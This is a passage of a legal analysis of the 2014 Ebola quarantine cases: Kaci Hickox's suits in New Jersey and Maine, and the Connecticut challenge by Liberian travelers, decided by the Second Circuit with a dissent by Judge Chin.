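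The interview covered her individual case, but her answers may not have been able to change the outcome. Under the policy the governors announced 90 minutes after Ludwig's call, someone who had treated Ebola patients faced quarantine no matter how careful they had been.

McNulty supported his finding by noting that officials had asked about the factors in CDC's guidance, such as how intense the exposure was and how long ago it occurred. Hickox relied on the same guidance, which recommended direct active monitoring for health workers like her. The dates weaken both arguments, because CDC issued the revised guidance on October 27, the day New Jersey released her, and officials could not have followed that version on the 24th.

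She also argued that the Constitution required the least restrictive means of protecting the public. The principle comes from a 1960 Supreme Court case about a state that ordered teachers to list every organization they belonged to, and several lower courts have extended it to civil commitment. McNulty saw no consensus clear enough to bind the officials. Even if the principle applied, he thought a reasonable officer could have chosen quarantine over letting her go home and report any symptoms herself.

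That comparison made the state's choice look easier than it was, because the ACLU of New Jersey brief had proposed direct active monitoring, a much stronger safeguard than self-reporting. Christie's own plan included another alternative, temporary housing for travelers without symptoms. Under that plan, only the disputed fever put Hickox among those sent to a hospital.

The commitment cases require the duration of confinement to be reasonably related to its purpose. Hickox argued that hers no longer was after her first negative test, and that the 72 more hours she was held matched neither her health nor a 21-day incubation period. McNulty replied that the incubation period would have justified a longer quarantine. The state had released her before even the shortest estimate of that period, which he gave as 8 days, had passed. The CDC puts the minimum at 2 days and the low end of the average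 at 8.

Her release on Monday makes more sense as the end of a fever watch than as the end of a quarantine. Only a week had passed since the last contact mentioned in the order, so she could still have fallen ill at any time in the next two weeks. Her exposure had not changed since Friday, but neither thermometer had shown a fever for more than two days.

### A confinement that must end

Hickox's remaining federal claims concerned procedure. She had received no hearing. The only recourse listed in the order was to write to the health department within ten days, which meant asking O'Dowd to reconsider her own decision. The order gave the department no deadline to reply and did not mention courts or lawyers. The ACLU of New Jersey added that Hickox had no pen or paper in the tent.

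In an emergency, the government may confine someone first and hold the hearing as soon as practicable. McNulty listed commitment cases in which courts had accepted different delays. One court allowed 48 hours of detention without a court order, and another accepted a preliminary hearing within 20 days. None of the cases clearly entitled Hickox to a hearing within 80 hours, and her release removed the need for one.

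McNulty did not fault the notice either. Commitment law gives people a right to a lawyer and a neutral decision-maker, and it requires the state to arrange the hearing itself, but Hickox had found no case requiring officials to explain all of this in the first order. McNulty weighed the usual due process factors, including the risk of a mistake, and concluded that the order, prepared quickly in an emergency, did not violate due process on its face.

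His argument about the risk of a mistake could apply to any quarantine for a disease with a known incubation period. Ebola appears within 21 days or not at all, so the confinement will "at some natural point expire". A person whom a court wrongly commits as dangerous may struggle for years to prove otherwise, whereas a healthy person in quarantine has only to stay healthy and loses at most three weeks to a mistake. The state can therefore quarantine someone with less procedure than an indefinite commitment would require.

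The argument is a good one, but a time limit caps the length of mistaken confinements without making them rarer. A state that confines many people who pose almost no risk can still do a great deal of harm, even if it holds each of them for only three weeks. The argument also depends on an enforceable limit. O'Dowd's order was to last until officials decided that Hickox was no longer a danger, and the 21-day maximum came from the regulation.

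A short confinement is also likely to end before anyone reviews whether it was justified. The ACLU of New Jersey brief warned that a delay of even a few days often lets the state complete a quarantine without any such check, and argued that a hearing should rarely need to wait more than about 24 hours. Both of Hickox's blood results had arrived within about 27 hours of her landing. McNulty treated the brevity of her confinement as a reason for less procedure, but it is a better reason for a faster hearing, because a slow one would probably come too late to help.

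### What the ruling left open

McNulty dismissed all three federal claims on September 2, 2016, because the officials had qualified immunity. He did not hold that the Constitution permitted the quarantine. He also left open whether the least restrictive means test applies to quarantine, whether an early negative test should end one, and how long a state may hold someone without a hearing. Some of his remarks went further in the state's favor, including one that its response seemed "measured and reasonable". But he made them before the state had produced any evidence, and he was taking the fever into account.

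Two claims under New Jersey law survived. The first was false imprisonment, which means detaining someone without legal authority. State law protects officials from liability for decisions meant to control disease, but only if they acted in good faith. Unlike with qualified immunity, the officials had to prove this defense, and McNulty ruled that it was too early to decide whether they could.

The other claim, false light, concerned Christie's statement that Hickox was "obviously ill". She had to show that he had portrayed her falsely and in a highly offensive way, and that he either knew the portrayal was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. McNulty observed that, on the facts alleged, doctors were worried that she might be ill but nobody had yet concluded that she was. That uncertainty helped the officials defend the quarantine because it gave them a reason to keep watching her, but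 it counted against Christie because he had stated as fact that she was ill.

### The 2017 settlement

The parties settled the surviving claims before trial, and McNulty signed the dismissal on July 28, 2017. Maine Public's *Hickox drops claim in exchange for quarantine rules* (2017) reports that she had sought at least $250,000. The *Settlement Agreement* (2017) provided no payment, and each side covered its own legal costs. Neither admitted liability. In return for dropping the suit, Hickox obtained an addendum to the state's Ebola protocols.

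Under the addendum, officials must use the least restrictive means necessary to prevent the spread of Ebola, and they must explicitly consider active and direct active monitoring before they confine anyone. A quarantine order must include the facts and medical reasons behind it, the alternatives officials tried or rejected, the reasons for rejecting them, and an end date if known. The quarantined person receives a copy within 24 hours.

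Several provisions in the *Settlement Agreement* respond to what happened at Newark. If an oral thermometer and another type disagree, officials must presume the oral reading is more accurate, provided the patient kept the thermometer under the tongue and had not just had a hot or cold drink. That presumption would have removed most of the evidence of Hickox's fever that McNulty relied on. Before deciding whether to continue someone's isolation, the department must ask CDC and the treating doctors for their written views. It may publicly disclose information about a suspected case only when public health or other compelling circumstances require it, and must check with the treatment team that the disclosure is medically accurate.

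The addendum also requires officials to give people written notice of their rights within 12 hours of taking them into custody. These include the rights to:

- hire and consult a lawyer;
- challenge the order in court;
- communicate with others, and have visitors when this is medically safe;
- receive notice of any hearing and take part in it, if necessary by telephone;
- present evidence and cross-examine witnesses.

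If someone seeks an emergency hearing, the department may not ask the court to postpone it by more than 48 hours. The quarantine continues in the meantime unless the commissioner or a court suspends it.

Hickox's lawyers called these terms a "Bill of Rights", as in the title of the ACLU of New Jersey's *Kaci Hickox’s settlement with Christie Administration creates quarantine ‘Bill of Rights’*. But according to WHYY's *New Jersey agrees to new quarantine rules to end Ebola suit*, Attorney General Christopher Porrino called the new protocols "consistent with existing law and regulations" and saw the outcome as further proof that the state had responded appropriately.

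Porrino had a point about the existing rules. The New Jersey Department of Health's *Quarantine and Isolation*, a set of model rules for local health boards, already called for the least restrictive means, a written account of rejected alternatives, and rights to a lawyer and to cross-examination. It also included two protections that the addendum lacks, a right to copy the board's records and a ten-day deadline for hearing an appeal, which the board could extend for good cause. But local boards did not have to adopt the model rules, and the state had issued the order against Hickox. The addendum made similar protections part of the state's own Ebola policy. Its thermometer rule and its 12-hour and 48-hour limits went beyond the model.

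Under the addendum, the person in quarantine must still find a lawyer and start the court case, and it sets no deadline for a judge to rule. It does not specify how likely infection must be, or how strong the evidence, before the state may confine someone. It applies only to Ebola, and for other diseases the regulation that New Jersey used against Hickox remained in force without amendment. The New Jersey Department of Health's *Reportable Communicable Diseases, Infections, and Conditions* (2025) records that the department readopted it unchanged in January 2024 for another seven years. In the same notice, the department proposed to renumber and amend the regulation and to repeal the model rules.

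## Maine 2014: a judge refuses to confine a nurse without symptoms

On October 27, 2014, the day Kaci Hickox left the hospital in Newark, Maine officials published an Ebola policy with her in mind. In *Kaci Hickox*, Miles quotes the press release from the state's public health agency, the Maine Center for Disease Control and Prevention (Maine CDC). The state would ask anyone who had treated Ebola patients to agree to 21 days of quarantine at home, even if they had no symptoms. The agency said this went beyond federal guidance "out of an abundance of caution" and mentioned a health worker about to arrive from New Jersey.

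Hickox refused. "I am not going to sit around and be bullied by politicians," she said, and on Thursday morning she went for a bicycle ride with her boyfriend, Ted Wilbur. The state went to court the same day. According to Dexter, the couple called her refusal civil disobedience, meant to make the state get a court order. He is otherwise very critical of Hickox, but he agrees that the law required the state to get one.

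New Jersey officials had confined Hickox on their own authority, and a judge considered their reasons only when she sued for damages. Maine had to justify its restrictions to a judge while they still mattered. Hickox had shown no sign of illness since arriving there, so the state could not rely on the disputed fever and had only her exposure as grounds.

### Three kinds of order

Maine's statute on notifiable diseases lets the state health department ask a judge for three kinds of order. One of Hickox's lawyers says in Boston University's *Shine Lecture lessons from Ebola on public health protection vs panic* that, as far as he knows, the statute had not been used before her case.

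Section 810, the Maine Legislature's *Emergency temporary custody*, lets a judge grant custody if the department submits an affidavit, a sworn written statement, showing by clear and convincing evidence that someone requires immediate custody to avoid a "clear and immediate public health threat". The judge may do so without first notifying the person if the affidavit explains why. A hearing must follow within 72 hours, not counting weekends and holidays. Custody can continue for at most five days after the hearing, unless the department seeks to commit the person to a facility.

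Section 811, the Maine Legislature's *Court procedures*, governs ordinary petitions. The court must hold a hearing within ten days, again not counting weekends and holidays. The person may testify and cross-examine witnesses, and has a right to a lawyer, whom the court appoints if the person cannot afford one. Until the hearing, the judge may make "such orders as it deems necessary" to protect others from infection. Section 811 sets no standard of proof for these interim orders.

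Section 812, the Maine Legislature's *Public health measures*, governs final orders. If the court finds clear and convincing evidence of a public health threat, it must order treatment or the least restrictive measures that would effectively protect the public. It can impose monitoring for up to 180 days before a further review, or commit someone to a facility for up to 30 days. These orders can be appealed, but they normally stay in force during the appeal.

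### What the state asked for

Bangor Daily News' *State petition requires monitoring travel limits on nurse Kaci Hickox* (2014) points out that the petition, which made nine requests, did not mention quarantine. But a governor's statement on the State of Maine website listed much the same measures as "what Maine considers an in-home quarantine". The measures would have kept Hickox out of shops, workplaces and buses until November 10, which was 21 days after her last contact with patients. She could have gone jogging in a park if she stayed three feet from other people. The judge therefore never had to decide whether the state could keep her inside her house.

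The requests matched CDC's federal guidance for people at "some risk", but the guidance left anything beyond monitoring to an assessment of the individual. Meyer, in *Will the Real Evidence-Based Ebola Policy Please Stand Up?*, calls the petition a strict application of the guidance. She also writes that Hickox at first offered less than even the most relaxed reading required, but had accepted that minimum by the time the case reached court. Both sides' positions were by then consistent with the guidance, so it could not settle the dispute.

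The state's evidence was an affidavit from Sheila Pinette, the director of Maine CDC. Dexter reports its main points:

- An infected person could develop symptoms, and so become infectious, at any time during the incubation period.
- The risk of symptoms was highest in the second week after exposure, which for Hickox had begun on October 28.
- Nurses giving daily direct care to patients were at greater risk than other health workers, and Hickox had done such work intensively.
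- Her roommate in Africa had caught Ebola without knowing how.

Pinette accepted that the period of risk from the roommate had passed, but the roommate's infection was still evidence that a careful health worker could catch the virus without noticing a mistake.

The point about the second week fits CDC's average incubation period of 8 to 10 days, since October 30 was the tenth day after Hickox's last contact with patients. However, it concerns when she would probably fall ill if she was infected, not how likely she was to be infected. Dexter cites no estimate of that likelihood from the affidavit.

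### Two orders in two days

Charles LaVerdiere, chief judge of the Maine District Court, signed a temporary order on Thursday, October 30. After a closed hearing on Friday morning, he replaced it with a much milder one.

| Measure | Petition | October 30 | October 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct active monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinate travel with health officials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No public transport | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
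| No public places or gatherings | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| No workplaces, except for health care | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Stay three feet from others | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Consult officials before leaving Fort Kent | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| Assessment of other activities as circumstances change | Yes | No | No |
| Possible federal travel restrictions if she wanted to leave Maine | Yes | No | No |
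| Report any symptoms immediately | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Added |

Dexter complains that only days earlier the judge had found the dropped restrictions valid. The first order came one day earlier, and Courthouse News' *Ebola Worries Not Enough to Pin Down Maine Nurse* reports that Judge LaVerdiere said it was needed to "maintain the status quo". On that account, the order gave him time to consider the arguments and did not decide whether the restrictions were justified.

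### From "no symptoms" to no need to confine

LaVerdiere wrote on Friday that Hickox "currently does not show any symptoms of Ebola and is therefore not infectious". He concluded that the state had not proved "at this time", by clear and convincing evidence, that it needed to limit her movements "to the degree requested" to protect others.

The first step, from no symptoms to not infectious, follows CDC's account of how Ebola spreads. It would not hold for measles.

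The second step, from not infectious to no need for restrictions, requires another premise. Hickox could have become infectious on any of the next ten days, perhaps in a crowded shop. LaVerdiere responded that she would need to be isolated if she developed symptoms, and that direct active monitoring would reveal them soon enough. The argument depends mostly on this claim about monitoring. The additional restrictions would protect almost nobody if monitoring would detect her illness in time. Otherwise, her good health on October 31 was little reassurance.

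The conditions the judge kept fit this reasoning. Health officials would check her every day, and she would coordinate her travel with them so the checks could continue if she left town. The duty to report symptoms covered the hours between checks. Dexter finds that duty redundant because CDC's monitoring guidance already included it. Even if it was, the court order left no doubt that the duty was binding.

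The CDC also wanted monitoring to identify people as soon as possible after symptoms began, so that officials could isolate them quickly. It said that officials could compel monitoring by legal order. LaVerdiere's order therefore still restricted someone without symptoms, even though Hickox was already cooperating.

Terry's *More on the Maine Ebola Order* quotes the order's closing paragraphs, in which LaVerdiere thanked Hickox and other health workers and criticized the "bad science" circulating about Ebola. He wrote that the public's fear was "not entirely rational" but was real, and he advised Hickox, but did not order her, to behave with it in mind. Hickox later said she would not go into town or other public places, although the order allowed her to.

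Governor Paul LePage objected that "we don't know what we don't know about Ebola". A similar argument had worked against Ellen Siegel in 1963, when she had the burden of proof. In Maine the state had that burden, so uncertainty about the risk counted against the restrictions.

### A settlement instead of a precedent

LaVerdiere had scheduled a full hearing for November 4 and 5, but the two sides settled on November 3, as Sherwood and Jenkins reported for Reuters in *Nurse Kaci Hickox and State of Maine Settle Quarantine Lawsuit*. They agreed to keep Friday's terms through November 10. In a new order quoted by Courthouse News, the judge wrote that "no further findings will be made" unless there was an emergency. No higher court reviewed the case, and an interim ruling by a trial judge does not bind other courts.

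LaVerdiere decided whether the restrictions were necessary under Maine's statute, which is a narrower question than whether a quarantine is reasonable under the Constitution. Some commentators have read the ruling more broadly. In *Courts as Ebola Educators* (2014), Burris wrote on the day of the order that it followed the best scientific evidence and CDC's recommendations, and showed the value of judicial review. *Domestic legal preparedness* (2024), a commentary by contributors from CDC and Emory University, cites the case as a recent example of the requirement that quarantines be reasonable.

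Meyer calls the outcome a compromise that applied only to Hickox, and rejects the idea that federal science had defeated state demagoguery. She notes that the judge had seen limited evidence and that a full hearing could have ended differently. Burris is right that the ruling was consistent with CDC's recommendations, but so was the petition. His point about judicial review is stronger, because the hearing led the judge to drop five restrictions within a day.

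The case may not have changed Maine's general policy. Miles wrote soon afterward that the state had brought its rules into line with CDC's, but CDC's *State Ebola Protocols* still listed Maine among the states with stricter policies at the end of August 2015.

### Whether the statute covered Hickox

Miles, a physician, argues that Maine had no power to quarantine Hickox. Under the Maine Legislature's *Definitions*, a public health threat is any condition or behavior that can reasonably be expected to put others at significant risk of infection. A condition counts as a threat if an infectious agent "is present in the environment" in circumstances that endanger people. Behavior counts as a threat if an "infected person" does certain things, such as acting in a way known to spread the disease. An infected person is someone whom doctors have diagnosed with the disease or found to carry the agent,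 and nobody had found Ebola in Hickox.

Pinette relied on the statute's broad opening definition. Recent exposure could perhaps count as a "condition", but then it is hard to see why the legislature defined an infected person so carefully. Meyer thinks it unclear whether the statute lets officials compel exposed people without symptoms to do anything, even accept the minimum monitoring that CDC recommended.

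The definitions mention quarantine only as a form of "prescribed care", which belongs to a separate procedure for an "extreme public health emergency". Such an emergency requires widespread exposure to a highly infectious agent, or an imminent threat of it. LePage had claimed "robust authority" to act, but Reason's *Maine's Governor Brags About His 'Robust Authority' to Quarantine Healthy, Ebola-Negative Nurses* argued that declaring such an emergency over Hickox would distort reality. Even after a declaration, the state would have had to prove its case to a judge by clear and convincing evidence, with a hearing within 48 hours.

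LaVerdiere ordered monitoring, so he must have assumed that he had some power over a person who was only exposed. Section 811 gives him a plausible basis, because its interim power refers to the dangers of infection and does not require the person to be infected. A final order under section 812 would have required a public health threat, and the definition of that term would have been a serious obstacle for the state. Meyer therefore thinks a full hearing would have been unlikely to produce a substantially different result.

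### Present health and future danger

Dexter argues that LaVerdiere considered only whether Hickox was dangerous at that moment. Ebola can begin suddenly and look like a cold or flu, and she was in the week when symptoms were most likely. She might sneeze or have a cut and then shake someone's hand before realizing she was ill. He would have restored the limits on public transport, public places and close contact, and treated her as infectious until the 21 days were over.

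The order did address future danger, through monitoring and a warning that symptoms would lead to isolation. Dexter quotes that warning but does not explain why the plan would fail. His handshake example also makes early Ebola sound more contagious than it usually is. The first symptoms are mostly "dry", and Pinette herself told the court that patients become more contagious as they get sicker. Hickox had just spent a month treating the disease, so she was less likely than most people to mistake it for a cold.

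Treating her as infectious for 21 days would also ignore the difference between exposure and illness. Dexter uses "quarantine" and "isolation" interchangeably, as he says in a footnote, which makes that difference easy to miss. If exposure alone justified the precautions used for a patient, the person's likelihood of being infected would hardly matter.

Dexter is still right that the risk lay in the hours between the first symptom and isolation, and that Hickox's good health on Friday was little evidence about those hours. His objection is most convincing for long-distance travel, because a passenger who develops a fever on a plane or a bus cannot leave immediately, and daily monitoring does not change that. LaVerdiere required Hickox to coordinate her travel, but only to keep the monitoring uninterrupted. He could have addressed much of Dexter's concern by keeping the ban on public transport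 and dropping the other four restrictions, which would have placed a fairly small burden on her.

### The standard of proof

Dexter also thinks Maine's standard of proof is too high. He would replace "clear and convincing evidence" with judicial discretion or a test that balances competing interests. He argues that the U.S. Supreme Court has usually required the higher standard where the government threatens one person's liberty for its own purposes, or indefinitely. He contrasts this with Hickox's case, where she faced about two weeks of restrictions for the safety of a whole community. The distinction between the government's purposes and the community's safety is weak, because one of the cases he cites concerned the commitment of people with mental illness, which can also serve to protect the public.

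His argument about the text is better. LaVerdiere cited section 811, which does not require clear and convincing evidence for an interim order, so the judge may have demanded more proof than he had to. But he had a good practical reason to demand it. Ten working days from October 30, allowing for Veterans Day, ran until November 14, four days after Hickox's incubation period ended. If weak evidence were enough for an interim order, the state could restrict someone for the rest of the incubation period without ever meeting the standard for a final order.

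A lower standard of proof might not have changed the result. If the state had to prove that Hickox was infected, it would probably have failed even under a "more likely than not" test because, as Meyer observes, even people with stronger exposure than hers would probably stay well. If it had to prove only that she posed some risk, Pinette's affidavit might have met even a high standard. But LaVerdiere asked whether the extra restrictions were necessary, and the points Dexter takes from the affidavit explain why Hickox might fall ill, not why monitoring would detect it too late. Nor would a lower standard help if Miles is right that the statute does not cover people who are only exposed, because the legislature would first have to change the definition.

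Dexter's argument from duration is stronger. Judge McNulty later accepted in the New Jersey case that a short detention can require less evidence than a long one. Maine could reasonably adopt a lower standard for restrictions that end with the incubation period. But Dexter's proposal is much broader, because section 812 also governs commitment to a facility for 30 days and monitoring for 180 days.

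## Connecticut 2014: quarantine without known exposure

Kaci Hickox had spent a month treating Ebola patients before New Jersey and Maine restricted her. In the same month, Connecticut confined eight people who had recently stayed in Liberia but, as far as anyone knew, had never been near a person with symptoms.

Governor Dannel Malloy, who was in a close race for re-election, declared a public health emergency on October 7, 2014. His order let the public health commissioner, Jewel Mullen, quarantine anyone she reasonably believed was exposed to Ebola, infected with it, or "otherwise at risk of passing" it. On October 16, Malloy and Mullen announced that anyone without symptoms who had traveled to an affected country would spend 21 days in quarantine at home. The CDC's guidance at the time, issued in August, recommended no limits on the movement of travelers without known exposure. Malloy's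 office called the state's policy "more stringent."

Most of the details come from the complaint filed by the Liberian Community Association of Connecticut (2016) and the people confined. No court tested these details, because the judges dismissed the federal claims at a stage when, as in Hickox's suit, they had to assume the allegations were true.

### The students

Ryan Boyko and Laura Skrip, doctoral students at the Yale School of Public Health, flew to Liberia in September to build a computer system for tracking Ebola cases. They treated no patients. They worked in a government building, traveled there by private car, avoided touching anyone, and washed often with sanitizer or chlorine. When Boyko developed a cough, they postponed their flight home, and a test on October 6 found no Ebola. A cameraman who had spent time at their hotel later fell ill, but CDC staff told them the contact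 posed "no risk" because his symptoms began after they last saw him.

They passed the screening at Kennedy Airport on October 11. Four days later Boyko's temperature reached 100.1°F, just under the 100.4°F benchmark that Hickox's lawyers had cited, and an ambulance took him to the hospital, where the fever subsided. Blood tests came back negative on October 16 and 17, and his doctors then took off their protective gear and shook his hand.

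Mullen nevertheless ordered Boyko confined to his apartment through October 30. She signed an equivalent order for Skrip, who had never had symptoms. Police stood outside both apartments day and night. According to the complaint, no agency supplied food, and Boyko could eat only because Yale sent him gift cards. He later left his doctoral program.

### The family

The Mensah-Siehs, a couple with four children, had won visas in a lottery and landed in New York on October 18. Federal officials questioned them for about an hour and let them go without mentioning quarantine or monitoring. Louise Mensah-Sieh's sister, Assunta Nimley-Phillips, drove them to her house in West Haven, Connecticut. On October 20 the city's health director called Nimley-Phillips and told her that the family could not leave the house for 21 days and that she had to take everyone's temperature three times a day.

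All six lived in one cold basement room with a bed, a couch and an air mattress. Police let only Nimley-Phillips and her adult daughter into the house and turned away a bishop who had brought milk and bread. When the daughter tried to pay for a pizza, officers told her money from inside the house was "contaminated."

Mullen had backdated the students' orders to October 10, so their 21 days ran from roughly when they left Liberia. The family's 21 days ran from the telephone call. The family had left Liberia on October 17, so the longest incubation period ended around November 7, but the state held them until November 10. The last few days had no obvious medical purpose.

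On October 27 the state softened its policy. Travelers without symptoms would now face mandatory active monitoring, and officials could quarantine them only after assessing their individual risk. According to the complaint, nobody reviewed the existing quarantines. The students remained confined until just after midnight on October 30, and the family remained confined for two more weeks.

Mary Jean O, an emergency physician who joined the lawsuit, returned to Connecticut under the new policy in February 2015. She had worked in units in Sierra Leone that held patients with suspected Ebola, which put her much closer to the disease than any of the eight. The state monitored her for 21 days but let her live at home without quarantine.

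### What the state's own law required

The Connecticut General Statutes' *Orders of quarantine or isolation. Appeal of order. Hearing* (2016) sets a fairly low first threshold for using the state's emergency power. The commissioner needs reasonable grounds to believe that a person is infected, exposed or "at reasonable risk of having a communicable disease," and a recent stay in Liberia might be enough. But as the Second Circuit judges describe the statute, she must also find that the person poses a significant threat to public health and that quarantine is necessary and the least restrictive alternative. The statute also imposes several procedural duties.

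| Duty under the statute | Students | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the individual's risk | None alleged | None alleged |
| Give a written order | Boyko at the hospital; Skrip five days late | Never |
| Explain the right to a hearing and a state-paid lawyer | Disputed for Boyko; Skrip five days late | Never |
| Renew the order after 20 days or end it | Ended on time, after Boyko pointed out the limit | Held for about 21 days without a written order |

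Two allegations are especially hard to reconcile with the statute. New Haven's health department had put Skrip under mandatory active monitoring on October 16, the day before Mullen confined her, so a less restrictive alternative was already in use. A spokesman for Mullen's department also said repeatedly that month, allegedly with her approval, that people in quarantine were "not sick and not a risk to public health." He may have meant that they posed no risk while they stayed home, but read literally, his statement contradicts the finding the statute required.

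An individual assessment might not have favored everyone. Louise Mensah-Sieh had worked at a hospital in Monrovia, and a careful official would have asked what her job was and when she left, since the complaint gives neither. The blanket policy treated her the same as her school-age children.

A city official made the call to Nimley-Phillips, and local health directors have their own quarantine power. Using it would not have excused the missing paperwork, because local directors must also give the order to the people confined and inform them of their rights (Connecticut General Assembly, 2020). Anyone they confine who requests a hearing in writing must get one within 72 hours, excluding weekends and holidays (Connecticut General Statutes, 2016).

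The state later interpreted "least restrictive" much more leniently. Under the Connecticut Department of Public Health's *Guidance for Use of Isolation Orders during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Connecticut* (2020), a patient with symptoms who did not need hospital care and had a home to go to could leave for "voluntary self-isolation," even though the patient might already have been infectious. The scale of the pandemic probably explains some of the difference, since the state could not have posted police outside every home.

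### Travel as a substitute for exposure

Judge Alfred Covello dismissed the suit, *Liberian Community Association of Connecticut v. Malloy*, in 2017. He relied heavily on the 1963 smallpox case, in which Judge Dooling had written that health officers could not ignore an "opportunity for exposure." Covello thought the family had had the same opportunity, and that their arrival from "a country in the throes of a deadly epidemic" gave Mullen probable cause to quarantine them.

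Ellen Siegel's doctors knew more than that she had had an opportunity for exposure. Her vaccinations had failed, which distinguished her even from her husband. Nothing comparable distinguished the Mensah-Siehs from others who left Liberia that month. Covello added that Mullen did not have to believe the family's claim that they had met nobody with Ebola, but the complaint does not describe any state official asking them whether they had.

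In a civil case, probable cause means reasonable grounds to believe that the governing legal standard allows the seizure. Covello took that standard from Governor Malloy's declaration, which covered anyone "at risk of passing" the virus. This approach lets a governor weaken the constitutional protection by wording a declaration broadly. If Covello had included the statute's necessity requirement, he would have had to consider whether monitoring was enough.

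In the students' case, Covello cited Boyko's fever and the contact with the cameraman, although the CDC had said that contact posed no risk. He found Skrip's quarantine reasonable because she had traveled with Boyko. But by the time Mullen signed the orders, Boyko's fever had gone and both hospital tests were negative, so his illness was weak evidence that Skrip was dangerous.

### No standing to challenge the next quarantine

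The Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal of the federal claims in August 2020. Judge Debra Ann Livingston, writing for the majority, first considered whether the plaintiffs had standing to seek an injunction against future quarantines. Standing requires an actual or imminent injury that a court could remedy. Skrip and two church leaders were in Liberia when the suit began and feared quarantine on their return.

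Livingston compared the plaintiffs to a man who had sued over chokeholds by the Los Angeles police. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not seek an injunction because he had not shown why officers who followed the city's policy were likely to choke him again. Connecticut's revised policy made monitoring the default, and the plaintiffs knew of nobody the state had quarantined under it. They argued that leaving the old quarantines in place after October 27 showed that officials would apply the new policy irrationally. Livingston thought this was weak evidence of how officials would make future decisions.

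All three judges agreed on standing, and the result follows from the precedents. It also means that a state can quarantine people under a harsh policy, then defeat a request for an injunction by softening the policy. The people already confined can then only seek damages. Skrip, the student who never had a symptom, had not asked for damages, so the ruling on standing ended her federal claims.

### Why commitment law did not apply

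Boyko and the family sought damages from Mullen. To overcome her qualified immunity, they had to identify a right that earlier law had put "beyond debate." Like Hickox, they relied on civil commitment law and its least restrictive means test. The Second Circuit had said in *Project Release v. Prevost* (1983) that this test applied to involuntary confinement "for any reason." The Supreme Court had written in *Jones v. United States* (1983) that commitment "for any purpose" requires due process.

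Livingston read both phrases more narrowly. *Project Release* referred to the various reasons a state might have for committing mentally ill people, such as caring for them or protecting others, and every due process case it relied on concerned mental illness. Under immunity law, courts may not define an established right "at a high level of generality," so Mullen could not have learned from a broad statement about commitment what the Constitution required in an Ebola outbreak.

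Livingston also wrote that quarantine involves "different public safety concerns" and "different liberty interests," but she barely explained the differences. She cited a California court's remark that infectious diseases differ from mental illness in ways that justify fewer procedural safeguards. One such difference might be that a quarantine expires by itself, as Judge McNulty pointed out in the New Jersey case. That is a reason to require less procedure, but not to confine people when monitoring would protect the public equally well.

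Livingston found no consensus in the infectious disease cases either. Of the rulings the plaintiffs cited, only the 2003 tuberculosis case from New York had applied the commitment standards to infectious disease, and one trial court's decision cannot clearly establish the law. *Shinnick* and *Strautz* had been more deferential to officials. The Maine court had required the least restrictive measure, but under a state statute. Connecticut's statute included the same test, but she considered that irrelevant because, under Second Circuit precedent, a state statute cannot clearly establish a federal right.

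She treated the procedural claims similarly. She reasoned that due process varies with the circumstances, so earlier cases will rarely settle a new claim, which makes due process "particularly fertile ground for qualified immunity." She also cited rulings that officials need not tell people about remedies they can find in published law. Those rulings are a poor fit for a family that had been in the country for two days and was confined to a basement without a written order.

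In their Fourth Amendment claim, the plaintiffs cited no case striking down a quarantine. Livingston concluded that it was not clearly unreasonable to quarantine people arriving from a country with an Ebola epidemic for the full incubation period, but she did not decide whether doing so was constitutional.

### Judge Chin's dissent

Judge Chin would have let the damages claims proceed. He accepted that controlling disease requires some intrusions on liberty, but wrote that they must rest on "scientific and not political considerations." He began with the warning in *Jacobson* about arbitrary treatment of particular people. Later Supreme Court cases provide a more exact rule: the government may restrict a fundamental liberty, such as freedom from physical restraint, only by means narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Chin argued that quarantine is a form of civil detention, so the rule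 applies to it.

He cited several courts that had considered milder measures for people who had, or were suspected of having, an infectious disease. In *Jolly v. Coughlin* (1996), for example, the Second Circuit sided with a prisoner whom officials confined to his cell after he refused a tuberculosis test for religious reasons. Livingston replied that *Jolly* applied a religious freedom statute, not due process.

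Chin then reviewed the complaint's allegations. People without symptoms could not transmit Ebola, the CDC had not recommended quarantine even for those at high risk, and monitoring was available. Connecticut had not assessed anyone individually, either at the start or after October 27, and had given the family no written notice. Chin accepted that in an emergency the hearing can come after the confinement, but said the state still had to give notice and an opportunity to challenge the order. He also noted that excessive restrictions discourage aid workers from going to epidemics where they are needed.

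He wrote that doctors had been dealing with Ebola for 22 months by the fall of 2014, but the epidemic was then less than a year old. Twenty-two months is roughly how long the whole epidemic lasted. The mistake does not weaken his argument, because the CDC had published its guidance before Mullen issued the orders.

Chin did not think that denying immunity required an earlier case with the same facts. The Supreme Court has said that a general constitutional rule can apply to new conduct with "obvious clarity." He thought the Connecticut statute resolved any doubt the cases left. He also considered it plausible that the officials had acted in bad faith, because they had allegedly imposed the quarantines in response to public fear during a close election, knowing they were unnecessary.

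His use of the statute is the weakest part of the dissent, given the precedent Livingston cited. The allegation about what the officials knew is much stronger. Immunity exists so that officials do not have to predict how courts will resolve open questions, and an official who confines people she knows are harmless has a weak claim to that protection. Livingston mentioned the spokesman's statement in her account of the facts but not in her analysis. Under her approach she did not need to discuss it, because the test is what every reasonable official would have known about the law, regardless of what Mullen believed about the risk.

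### How immunity keeps the law unclear

The plaintiffs had asked the court to rule on the constitutional question even if it found Mullen immune. The majority declined, citing the Supreme Court's advice to "think hard, and then think hard again" before turning a small case into a large one. Courts once had to decide whether an official had violated the Constitution before asking whether the law was clear. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), they have been allowed to skip the constitutional question.

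In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2017), the ACLU and Doctors Without Borders warned the Second Circuit that if a court grants immunity because the law is unclear and does not clarify it, the next official can raise the same defense. They added that much of quarantine law predates modern due process cases, and that another outbreak was likely to raise the same questions.

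The 2014 cases show how this happens. Livingston cited McNulty's ruling to show that courts had reached no consensus on a least restrictive means test, and McNulty had also left open whether the Constitution requires one. An official in the next outbreak could cite both decisions and still not know what the law allows her to do.

Immunity blocks only damages, so a person still in quarantine can ask a court for release, as Siegel did. But a 21-day quarantine will usually end before an appeals court can rule. A state judge may also decide the case under a state statute, as in Maine, without ruling on the constitutional question.

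The plaintiffs' remaining option was state law. The Second Circuit said the dismissal did not prevent them from refiling their claims for false imprisonment and negligence. Connecticut protects state employees from personal liability unless their conduct was "wanton, reckless or malicious." This standard is hard to meet, but a court applying it would have to consider what Mullen knew about the risk, which the federal courts never did.

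## Whether monitoring could replace confinement

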